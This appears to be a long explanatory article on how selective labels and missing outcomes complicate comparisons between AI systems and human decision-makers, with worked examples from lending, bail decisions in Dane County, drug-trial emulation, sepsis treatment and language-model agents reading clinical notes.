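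Simulated patients have the same problem of hidden information, because the simulator learns from the same records. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who were already dying, the simulator may predict that the drug causes death. The review *Medical world models* (2026) warns that an incorrect simulator can amplify bias and calls for testing learned policies on new patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry* identifies evaluation as the main barrier to using reinforcement learning in hospitals.

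Pickard and colleagues cite a 2023 reinforcement learning study of treatment records which suggested that the best policy might give steroids to fewer sepsis patients than doctors do. They contrast this with evidence from randomized trials that steroids probably reduce deaths. Both findings could be right if steroids help on average but doctors give them to some of the wrong patients. Doctors may also have given steroids to patients who were sicker than their records showed, which would make a helpful drug look harmful.

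## What have studies of lending records shown?

Lending is the cleanest example of selective labels, because an analyst comparing an AI with a loan officer lacks only the repayment behaviour of the refused applicants. Hospitals can often find out what happened to patients whom doctors did not treat, but a loan that was never made has no repayment record. The rest is known, since a refusal earns nothing and the lender's own systems record what each loan earns or loses.

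Besides interviews, officers may rely on things like a document that looked altered or bad news about a local employer. Even the recorded facts can depend on an officer's impressions. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost British lender whose examiners met applicants in its branches and decided on the spot. The examiners generally recorded earnings and employment only for people they expected to approve, so a blank in the file partly reflected the examiner's opinion.

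### Reject inference

Lenders usually predict default with a scorecard, a model trained on past borrowers. Reject inference is the industry's name for methods that also use the refused applicants, by guessing how they would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, describe the main ones:

- **Labelling** gives each refused applicant a made-up outcome. The crudest version counts them all as defaulters. Another, called hard cutoff, scores them with a model trained on approved borrowers and counts those above a chosen risk as defaulters.
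- **Extrapolation** applies the approved borrowers' predicted default rates to refused applicants with similar files.
- **Reweighting** counts approved borrowers more heavily if their files resemble those of refused applicants.
- **Parceling** sorts refused applicants into bands of predicted risk and assigns defaults at random within each band, at a rate the analyst can set higher than the one for approved borrowers.

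For the lender with 1,000 identical files, these methods give very different answers.

| Method | Default rate assumed for the refused | Estimated default rate for all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the refused as defaulters | 100% | 59% |
| Hard cutoff at 25% | 0% | 9% |
| Extrapolation or reweighting | 18% | 18% |
| Parceling, with risk raised by 30% | 23.4% | 20.7% |
| Truth | 42% | 30% |

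Extrapolation and reweighting make the same error as replay. Hard cutoff makes a larger one, because the predicted risk of 18% is below the cutoff and so the method counts all 500 refused applicants as good borrowers. Parceling gives the right answer only if the analyst already knows that refused applicants default 2.33 times as often as approved ones.

Counting every refused applicant as a defaulter would lead the lender to refuse everyone, which happens to be the best policy for these files. But it would also lead the lender whose officer tosses a coin to refuse everyone, even though approving everyone would earn that lender 280.

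The Heckman model estimates approval and default together. It allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated, and this correlation represents the officer's hidden information. If all the files are identical, the log contains only two usable numbers, the approval rate and the default rate among approved applicants. The model must also estimate the correlation, so it has three unknowns and no single solution. If the files vary more, the model can produce a single answer, but that answer may depend on assuming that the unexplained parts are normally distributed.

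The Heckman model is meant for lenders whose staff used unrecorded information, whereas extrapolation and reweighting assume that approval depended only on recorded facts. In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, staff turn down applicants with a County Court Judgment (a British court order over an unpaid debt) even when the scorecard would accept them. If the judgment isn't in the data, that assumption fails, and the approved borrowers are safer than refused applicants who look the same on file.

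Reject inference has had modest results in practice. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls its benefits questionable. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019) found that parceling and a form of reweighting did about as well as ignoring refused applicants.

### Lending to a random sample

A lender can also find out how refused applicants behave by lending to some of them. Suppose the lender with identical files picked 100 of its 500 refused applicants at random and gave them loans. About 58 would repay and 42 would default, for a loss of 68. The margin of error on the 42% default rate would be about 10 points, so the lender could conclude that the true rate is above the break-even rate of 25%. It would then know not to adopt a policy that would lose 340 on the 500 refused applicants.

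Few researchers have had data on randomly approved loans. Kozodoi and colleagues obtained such data from Monedo, a company that made small loans and normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. They trained scorecards on the company's ordinary borrowers, with and without reject inference, and tested them on the randomly approved loans. The table shows the average default rate if the company lent to the 20% to 40% of applicants with the lowest predicted risk.

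| Training method | Default rate among those chosen |
|---|---|
| Ignore the refused | 23.9% |
| Count all the refused as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Heckman model (best version) | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

The last method, the researchers' own, labels only a small, carefully chosen set of refused applicants, because labelling them all adds more noise than information. Even so, it lowered the default rate by less than two percentage points.

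Missing outcomes mattered more when the researchers tried to predict a scorecard's performance. Predictions based on approved borrowers alone were typically 3.6 percentage points off the true default rate. A doubly robust estimate was 11.7 points off, partly because it required predicting outcomes from a very large number of variables. The researchers' Bayesian method was 1.3 points off. It uses existing risk scores to draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, calculates the scorecard's performance, and averages the results over many draws. In a simulation, testing on approved borrowers alone gave a predicted default rate of about 1% when the true rate was 21%.

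These results are encouraging for lenders like Monedo, which approved loans automatically and so left little room for hidden information, but they are less relevant to a bank whose officers interview applicants. For the lender with identical files, the Bayesian method would assign defaults to refused applicants at 18%, the rate among approved borrowers, and miss the problem entirely. In simulations where staff overrode the scorecard using a hidden factor, the Bayesian estimates became less accurate but remained better than the alternatives. The Heckman model became the best training method once staff overrode more than about a fifth of decisions.

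### How far a bank's credit score can move

Most lenders have no random sample. Rambachan and colleagues therefore used their bounds to ask how much the missing outcomes could matter at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank received 372,346 applications for personal loans between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third became loans, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months.

The bank or the applicants, who could decline its offers, could have had the hidden information. The researchers assumed that applicants without loans would have defaulted between 1 and Γ times as often as borrowers with the same records.

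The researchers trained a credit score on part of the data and tested it on the rest. One measure was the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. Assuming no hidden information (Γ = 1), the AUC was 0.637. Allowing for some hidden information (Γ = 1.5), it could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705, so the score might be only slightly better than chance or considerably more useful than it appeared.

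The score's mean squared error was 0.143 with Γ at 1, and between 0.138 and 0.182 with Γ at 2. These errors are high for loans that so rarely default, since predicting a 2% chance of default for every funded loan would give an error of about 0.02. The figures are therefore more useful for showing how sensitive an evaluation can be to Γ than for judging a bank's score.

The choice of Γ also affects who gets credit. The researchers built a second score using the worst default rates allowed when Γ is 2. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching between the two scores would change 10.1% of all decisions.

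A difference between income groups was more robust. With Γ at 1, the original score's mean squared error was 24% higher for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes, and the ranges for the two groups stayed separate until Γ reached 1.69. By AUC, however, the groups barely differed even with Γ at 1.

These ranges depend on the assumption that applicants without loans are at least as risky as borrowers, which may not be true here. Some of these applicants had probably found better offers elsewhere, and people with better offers may well be safer than their records suggest. If so, the score's true performance could lie outside the ranges.

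### Loan examiners who were good at the wrong task

The British lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied made loans averaging about £290 at annual interest rates of more than 600%. It assigned first-time applicants to examiners in rotation within each branch, matching immigrants with examiners of the same background. The assignment of 45,507 applicants to 254 examiners was therefore nearly random. The examiners could not change the interest rate or the size of the loan, so their only decision was whether to lend.

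As in the New York bail study, the researchers started with the people whom the most lenient fifth of decision-makers had accepted and compared ways of refusing more of them. The next most lenient fifth of examiners refused an extra 8.5% of applicants.

| How the extra 8.5% were chosen | Change in default rate | Change in profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| Machine learning, all characteristics | −4.8 points | +£38 |
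| Machine learning without nationality, age or gender | −3.9 points | +£33 |
| Purchased credit score | −0.5 points | +£9 |

Examiners were much better than the credit score at avoiding defaults, though not as good as the algorithm. But the applicants they rejected were so profitable that rejecting applicants at random would have cost the lender less. Most of the variation in profit came from repeat borrowers, many of whom were late with their first loan.

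The most likely explanation is the examiners' pay. Their bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with early defaults, but did not depend on long-run profit. Immigrants and older people tended to default early more often than others who were equally profitable in the long run. Among applicants close to the line between approval and refusal, immigrants brought in £570 more than people born in Britain, and older applicants £347 more than younger ones. When the researchers used early default as the outcome, they found no clear difference between the groups.

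An algorithm trained to minimise early defaults would probably have made the same mistake. This complicates the comparison between people and machines, because much of the profit advantage of the algorithm studied came from having a different goal from the examiners. The lender might have made a similar gain by changing the examiners' bonuses, although examiners tended to leave within months, which made it hard to reward them for long-run results.

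Dobbie and colleagues also estimate that profit would rise by £55 per applicant, or 21%, if the algorithm made every decision. The evidence for this figure is weaker than for those in the table because the researchers had to estimate profits for applicants who took no loan and assume that there was no hidden information. They checked that the algorithm predicted profits well for borrowers it had not seen in training. But an examiner had approved those borrowers too, so the check could not show whether the predictions were wrong for applicants who had been refused.

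More profit for the lender does not mean applicants would be better off. The researchers note that the effects of such expensive credit on borrowers are largely unknown.

### A random split between underwriters and a machine

The most direct evidence comes from one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which randomly assigned each application to either human underwriters or an automated system (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021, *Rise of the Machines*). About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

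| | Machine compared with human underwriters |
|---|---|
| Profit rate | 2.7 points higher (10.2% more than the human rate of 26.4%) |
| Default rate | 1.6 points lower (a 6.8% reduction) |
| Annual interest rate | 0.44 points higher |

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The machine did better on riskier and more complicated loans, where an experienced underwriter might have been expected to notice something useful. After adjustment for the type of car, the dealer and the loan's terms, the machine's profit advantage was about 4.2 points for borrowers with both low credit scores and high debts relative to income, and 1.8 points for everyone else.

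Incentives again seem to explain part of the result. The lender restricted risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan, and just below that limit they could still make an attractive offer. Compared with the machine, they approved a larger share of these loans, lent to riskier borrowers, and charged lower interest rates. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the machine.

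Randomization made the applications comparable, but the study mainly compares the roughly 7% that became loans. An underwriter can raise the average profit per loan by making fewer loans. In the example with identical files, the officer earned 140 on 500 loans, or 0.28 per loan. An officer who lent to only 100 steady applicants would earn 0.60 per loan but 60 in total. To decide whether to replace its underwriters, the company would need to compare profit per application, including applications that earned nothing.

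The experiment is still strong evidence that the underwriters' discretion did more harm than good on the riskier loans. Any private impressions they had did not help enough to make up for their mistakes and their incentive to win business.

### Letting people adjust the machine's recommendation

Other experiments kept people involved and varied how freely they could depart from a model's recommendations. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that recommends credit limits to businesses whose customers pay after delivery. They randomly gave about half of 428 businesses a slider for adjusting the recommended limit. Compared with the others, the businesses with the slider moved 18% further from the recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more.

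The improvement came only from customers that were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, businesses with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more sales, so they may have taken the extra risk deliberately.

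These results seem to conflict with the car-loan study, in which people did worst on complicated cases. One difference is that the businesses were judging their own customers and could learn a good deal about them from past dealings. They also started from the model's recommendation and changed it only when they chose to. But the trial was short, and one of its two measures of success was a credit score produced by the company's own model. Costello also sits on the company's advisory board.

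Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses and lets loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit when they used more soft information, such as impressions that are hard to express in numbers. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

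ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's advice instead of accepting it automatically. A record of officers who routinely accepted such advice would therefore understate what they could contribute.

### Loan terms and changing economic conditions

Real lenders also choose the amount, interest rate and length of a loan, which the lender example has so far left out. Each combination has its own potential outcome. Someone who repays at 10% interest might default at 20%, or go to another lender. Records of loans made at one interest rate therefore provide little evidence about an AI that would charge a different rate, even for applicants whom the officer approved.

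In the car-loan experiment, the machine's loans carried annual interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. On a five-year loan repaid in equal instalments, that comes to a little over 1% of the amount borrowed, so the extra interest alone could explain a sizeable part of the 2.7-point gap in profit. It cannot easily explain the lower default rate, because higher payments should make default more likely. The British study avoids this problem because its examiners had no control over the loan terms.

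Unfinished loans cause another difficulty. Many of the car loans were still running when Jansen and colleagues analysed the data, so they estimated the remaining defaults with a model trained on older loans. Such estimates can be wrong if the economy changes before the loans end. The problem seems small here, because the 18,887 loans with complete follow-up showed a similar profit gap of 2.5 points.

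Comparing different periods is riskier. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation, explains that the Chinese lender used officers alone from 2016 to 2020, AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and both after that. If profits had fallen in 2021, the cause could have been the AI, the pandemic or a change in who applied. The car lender avoided this problem by using underwriters and the machine at the same time, so economic conditions were the same for both.

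Even a fair comparison applies only to the conditions in which it was made. Khoei points out that some lenders still rely mainly on human underwriters despite the apparent advantages of automation. One possible reason is that a model trained on ordinary years may fail in an unexpected shock. At the lender whose officer tosses a coin, approving all 1,000 applicants earns 280 when 82% of them repay. If a recession lowered the repayment rate to 74%, approving everyone would lose 40, but a model trained on the old records would keep doing so. An officer who heard that a large local employer was closing could stop lending to its workers before any of them missed a payment.

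## What do randomized trials say about the comparison?

The car lender that split its applications at random could let a machine approve loans by itself. Courts and hospitals often need a person to make the final decision, but they can still randomize whether that person sees an algorithm's advice. One such trial, in the bail courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, found none of the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues had simulated for New York.

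### The Dane County trial

At a first court appearance in Dane County, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The trial concerned the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

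Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge received it in only about half. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, which made the split essentially random. The judge could ignore the recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. An earlier version (2024) gives the number of cases in each combination.

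| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Judges agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it. But they set cash bail about as often with it as without it (25.6% of cases versus 25.2%), and none of the differences in error rates was statistically significant, either overall or within groups defined by race or sex.

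### How to measure a change in errors that nobody can count

A judge can err here by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Selective labels hide the second kind of error, so the judge's total error rate is unknown, with or without the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the trial data can still be used to estimate the difference between the total error rates with and without the PSA.

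The lender could use the same method. Suppose it randomly divides 2,000 applicants between an officer working alone and the same officer with an AI's advice. Each group contains about the same number of people who would repay. The lender doesn't know this number, G.

| | Officer alone | Officer with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 410 | 430 |
| Loans in default | 90 | 70 |
| Good applicants refused | G − 410 | G − 430 |

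With advice, the officer makes 20 fewer bad loans and refuses 20 fewer good applicants. That is 40 fewer mistakes, whatever G is. For the bail trial, the same reasoning gives

change in total cost of errors = (FN₁ − FN₀) − ℓ × (TN₁ − TN₀)

FN is the share of all arrestees who got a signature bond and committed a crime, and TN is the share who got one and did not. The subscript 1 means the judge saw the PSA, and 0 means the judge did not. The weight ℓ is how much a needless bail order counts relative to a missed offence. The formula uses outcomes only for people the judge released, so none are missing.

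The method allows for the judge having used any amount of hidden information, because the researchers randomized the advice, not the decision. They still have to assume that arrestees behaved the same whether or not the judge saw the PSA, and that seeing it in one case did not affect the judge's decisions in others. They used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible.

The trial could have missed a moderate benefit. A quarter of the arrestees committed a new crime, and with about 945 cases in each group, the gap in crime rates would need to be around four percentage points to be statistically significant in a simple comparison.

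### What if the PSA had made every decision?

The PSA never decided a case on its own in the trial, but the researchers know what it recommended for every arrestee. Among the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, only those where the judge and the PSA disagreed affect the comparison. In 195 of them, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, so the court knows whether that person committed a crime. In the other 89, the PSA recommended release and the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows whether the person would have committed a crime if the judge had released them.

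Because of those 89 cases, we can only estimate a range for the difference in error rates. The range is about 19 percentage points wide if needless bail and missed offences count equally. Including the other half of the trial, in which judges saw the PSA, narrows it to about 15 points or less because fewer outcomes are missing there. Those judges released 89% of the people for whom the PSA recommended release, compared with 85% when judges did not see it.

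Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have led to substantially more needless cash bail. When the outcome was a new crime, the judge's decisions were better if a needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offence. The longer version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the PSA was not clearly better at any of them.

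The paper's summary says that replacing the judge with an algorithm gives worse results. That is too strong if missed offences and needless bail count equally, because the overall comparison for new crimes is then inconclusive. No weighting of these two errors favours the PSA, partly because some outcomes are missing. As the harsher rule, the PSA should do well when missed offences matter far more than needless bail. But some of the 89 people it would have released might have committed crimes, and the data can't rule out that this would cancel its advantage.

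The researchers also looked for cases in which a judge should defer to the PSA. Under the best rule they found, the judge would defer only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the PSA also included a flag for violence. In the worst case, this rule would lower the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

The method works for any rule that the researchers can apply to every file, so they also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They gave it the facts behind the PSA and asked it to weigh the risk of unnecessary jail against the risks of release. Like the PSA, it would have imposed much more needless cash bail than the judge did, and it usually was not clearly better at avoiding missed offences. The prompt did not include local crime rates or past outcomes, so the model had little basis for choosing how cautious to be. The result is weak evidence about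 how a model trained on the county's own cases would perform.

### What the trial leaves open

The analysis uses interim data from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, or about 40% of the cases enrolled. The county heard results from the whole trial in January 2024, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, but the 2025 comparison with the PSA alone still relies on the interim data. The analysis also includes only first arrests, which leaves out many decisions about people who return to court. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) describes a larger Dane County dataset in which 968 of 4,445 arrestees had at least two cases.

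The definition of an error is a bigger limitation. It depends only on what the person would do on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even someone who would pay the bail and commit the same crime. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes also considering what the person would do under cash bail. This distinguishes people whose crimes cash bail would prevent from those who would offend either way and those who would offend only if the judge set cash bail. The error rate also ignores other factors that judges must consider by law, including ties to the community.

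### Why did New York look so different?

In the New York simulation, an algorithm reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In Dane County, the PSA did not help judges. These findings are easy to reconcile, because the simulated judges always followed the algorithm, while the real judges went against the PSA in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it. It is harder to explain why an algorithm would have beaten the judges in New York but not in Dane County.

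| | New York simulation | Dane County trial |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Model trained on local cases | Fixed formula with nine facts |
| Main outcome | Missed court dates | New crimes |
| Judges' share of jail or cash bail | 26.4% | 25.2% |
| Algorithm's share | 26.4% or lower | 36.5% |
| Missing outcomes | Filled in from similar defendants | Left as a range |

The choice of outcome explains little. The Dane County researchers also studied missed court dates, and the threshold at which the judge did better was almost the same as for new crimes.

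The cut-off for recommending bail probably explains much more. Kleinberg and colleagues had the algorithm jail as many people as the judges did, so they tested whether it chose the right ones. The PSA recommended cash bail 11 percentage points more often than the Dane County judge set it. If setting bail for someone who would not commit a crime is as bad as failing to set it for someone who would, cash bail makes sense only for people with more than a 50% chance of committing one. Only a quarter of arrestees committed a crime, so a rule that sets bail for 36.5% of them must include many who would not. A formula can rank people well and still fail this test because its cut-off is too low.

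A second trial of the PSA supports this explanation. In Utah, Imai and colleagues studied 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges who did not see the PSA set cash bail in about 82% of cases, while the PSA recommended something harsher than release in only 34%. The PSA was thus much more lenient than the judges in Utah, though it had been harsher than the judge in Wisconsin. When the Utah judges saw the PSA, they released people without bail in about 24% of cases, compared with 18% when they did not. The more heavily the researchers counted cash bail as a harm, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked.

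New York's figures pool many judges, so part of the algorithm's gain there may come from replacing their inconsistent standards with one. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the Dane County decisions as those of a single judge, which leaves less inconsistency for an algorithm to remove.

The PSA may also be a weaker algorithm than the New York model, which learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, because it scores defendants the same way everywhere. The trial can't separate the effect of a weaker algorithm from that of the cut-off, but its published data could help. Someone could raise the PSA's cut-off until it recommends cash bail in 25.2% of cases, then recalculate the range. The new range would probably be wider, because the PSA would release more of the people for whom the judge set bail.

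The results also differ partly because the Dane County researchers assumed nothing about the missing outcomes and often got an inconclusive range. The trial is better evidence about the PSA, but it doesn't show that the New York gains weren't real. Testing those gains would require a trial of a locally trained model set to detain as many people as the judges do.

### How often do records agree with drug trials?

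Medicine offers a broader check on estimates from records, because researchers can try to reproduce completed drug trials using data from ordinary care. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023) describes RCT-DUPLICATE, the largest such effort to use insurance claims. Wang and Schneeweiss copied the designs of 32 trials, matched patients on more than 100 recorded characteristics, and registered each plan before looking at the results.

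| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closest copies | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The figures for the closest copies are encouraging, but the researchers defined that group after the main analysis. They had also selected trials for which the claims data recorded the most important facts. Results from other data have been worse. In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020) used a national registry to repeat the comparisons from 141 cancer trials and found agreement on the size of the survival effect in as few as 56% of them.

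Predicting a trial before it ends is a harder test, because analysts can't change their methods to match the answer. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) gives predictions for seven trials, six of which now have results. Four of the six predictions were close enough to the results for chance to explain the difference. The best prediction was for a diabetes trial called SOUL. Patients on the drug had 0.86 times the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths of those on placebo, and the prediction was 0.85. Without adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the prediction would have been 0.54.

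Adjustment does not always work. In another diabetes trial, SAVOR-TIMI, the drug made no difference to cardiovascular risk, with a ratio of 1.00, but the adjusted estimate from claims data was 0.81 (confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86). This false benefit was about as large as the benefit that OVISS, the vasopressin study, reported for its rule. The webinar lists poor information on patients' social and economic circumstances as a common problem when researchers compare an expensive new drug with a cheap old one.

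These agreement rates probably overstate how often studies of AI treatment policies would agree with randomized trials. Most of the RCT-DUPLICATE studies compared patients starting one drug with similar patients starting another, and estimated one average effect. An AI policy may treat patients whom doctors left untreated, change the dose every few hours, and differ most from doctors in cases where the doctors relied on information missing from the records.

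The webinar also describes a useful safeguard called "benchmark, expand, calibrate". Researchers first check whether they can reproduce the result of a completed trial from their records. If they can, they apply the same data and methods to a new question and test how much the answer would change if its error were as large as the error in the first. A hospital evaluating an AI for sepsis could start by trying to reproduce a known trial of vasopressin. Failure would be a clear warning, but success would be weaker evidence because nobody can test the assumption that the error is similar for both questions.

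### Testing a sepsis policy on physicians

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that used written cases instead of patients. The experiment tested an AI that recommends fluids and vasopressors and had already looked better than doctors when evaluated on hospital records.

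On the records of 6,928 patients not used in training, the AI scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The advantage disappeared for some complex patients. For example, the AI scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors where the reasonable treatments varied widely, though that gap could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case.

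| How the treatment was chosen | Share rated optimal |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 47.1% |
| Always following the AI's recommendation | 31.8% |
| Physicians shown the AI's recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physicians shown two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians shown options to avoid | 42.9% |

An AI that beat doctors on average in the records did worse than they did on hard cases. The two results are compatible, since there were also signs in the records that it might struggle with complex patients. But a hospital that looked only at the average would have missed the problem in the cases where doctors most want help.

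The physicians who saw the AI's recommendation did better than the AI, and possibly better than physicians working alone, although the second difference was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better. Some said that disagreeing with the AI made them think harder about the patient. A replay of old records can't measure how the advice affects doctors, because it compares the AI's decisions with decisions that doctors made without the AI.

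The experiment used experts' opinions and did not measure survival. If the experts share other doctors' mistaken habits, they could give low ratings to an AI that has found a better treatment. The records include actual deaths, but weighted importance sampling has ranked random doses above doctors' decisions in other sepsis data.

### Cheaper ways to run a trial

An ordinary trial wastes much of its effort on cases where the human and the AI agree. An organisation could instead have both record a decision and toss a coin only when they differ. Suppose they disagree in 30% of cases, as in Dane County, and an ordinary trial would need 10,000 cases to detect a given benefit. If outcomes vary about as much when they disagree as when they agree, the alternative trial would need about 3,000 cases, with a coin toss in about 900 of them.

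Some disagreements between the judge and the PSA can be evaluated without randomization. In the 195 Dane County cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, the court already knows what the person did on release. Outcomes are missing only for the 89 people for whom the judge set bail against the PSA's recommendation. To learn which crimes cash bail prevents, the court would have to randomize the 195 cases as well.

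In such a trial, a court would have to randomly release some people whom a judge wanted to hold, which is much harder to justify than making a few unprofitable loans. Judges would also have to commit to a decision before the coin toss, and they might take less care if they knew the toss could override their decision.

Silent running carries less risk. The organisation runs the AI on live cases and stores its decisions without showing them to anyone, as Dane County did with the PSA in half of its cases. This shows how often the AI would disagree with people, and therefore how large a trial would have to be. It can also expose practical faults, such as facts that reach the file only after the decision. But as with an old log, the outcomes of the decisions people didn't make are still missing.

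A staged roll-out gives the AI to different people at different times. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, recommend a version in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it on randomly assigned dates. Suppose doctors who have never used an AI make errors in 20% of cases. The rate falls to 15% when they first get it, rises to 18% once they stop checking its advice, and reaches 24% if the hospital then takes it away. The lasting benefit is two points rather than the initial five, and the doctors have become worse at working alone.

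Randomizing case by case, as in Dane County, can blur these effects. A judge who decides one case without the PSA may have learned from seeing it in earlier cases, so the comparison is no longer with a judge who has never used it. An earlier test for such carry-over in Dane County found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that it may have had too few cases to detect it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the county's data to simulate how the estimated effect could change when several judges see the PSA in different shares of their cases. Of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

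Their design corrects this bias, but its estimates are noisier because it randomizes decision-makers, who are far fewer than cases. A large hospital group probably has enough decision-makers for this to work, but a county court with one or two judges would have to randomize cases instead and accept some carry-over.

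## What is different when the replacement is a language-model agent?

Most of the AIs described so far read a fixed table of facts and chose between a few options. A language-model agent is a system built on a language model that can use tools and act over many steps. It could read a loan officer's notes, question applicants and propose loan terms that nobody had offered. Each of these abilities changes what we can learn from a log of human decisions.

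### Notes can record what used to be hidden

Less information is hidden from an AI that can read more of the record. In the study of heart-attack testing, for example, adding electrocardiograms reduced the model's overestimates of risk. Written notes could help in the same way.

Suppose a clerk at the lender with 1,000 identical files writes a one-line note about each applicant, and the note is favourable for 80% of steady applicants and 20% of shaky ones. An AI that reads the notes could approve the 500 applicants with favourable notes and earn 140, as much as the officer. The standard estimates of its earnings would still be too high, at about 253, because the officer also used interviews to pick out the steadier applicants among those with favourable notes.

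### Notes also record what people concluded

Now suppose the officer writes the notes after each interview, putting "good candidate" for people the officer will approve and "vague about income" for the rest. An AI that reads these notes can copy the officer's decisions and earn 140 in a test on old cases. If the lender dismisses the officer, nobody writes the notes, so the AI again has 1,000 identical files and can earn nothing from them.

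Doctors' actions leave similar traces. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research which found that patients with normal white blood cell counts from tests at unusual times were less likely to survive three years than patients with abnormal counts. A blood test in the middle of the night often means a doctor is worried.

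The researchers trained models on billing records from 42.9 million admissions at 973 US hospitals. The records included what staff ordered on the first day and basic facts about the patient and hospital, but no test results. The table compares how well these models and published models that used full medical records ranked patients by risk.

| Outcome | AUC from first-day charges | AUC from full records |
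|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is rough because the full-record models came from only two hospitals. Sicker patients also need more treatment, so the charges partly reflect the illness. Even so, a model can predict deaths well without adding anything to what the doctors already suspect. It can also mislead them when they order a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, because a model that learned from the order may still predict a high risk.

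Some records also contain information from after the decision. *LeakBench* (2026) reports that a model's score for identifying patients who die rose from 0.242 to 0.444 when the model could use variables that were not available at admission. Deleting late entries does not remove every clue. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that doctors' daily notes can contain discharge plans before anyone formally discharges the patient.

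*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured how much such text helps language models. The study gave four models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

| Text given to the models | Correct | Correct with diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Information from arrival and earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
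| Summary of the kind used in benchmarks | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

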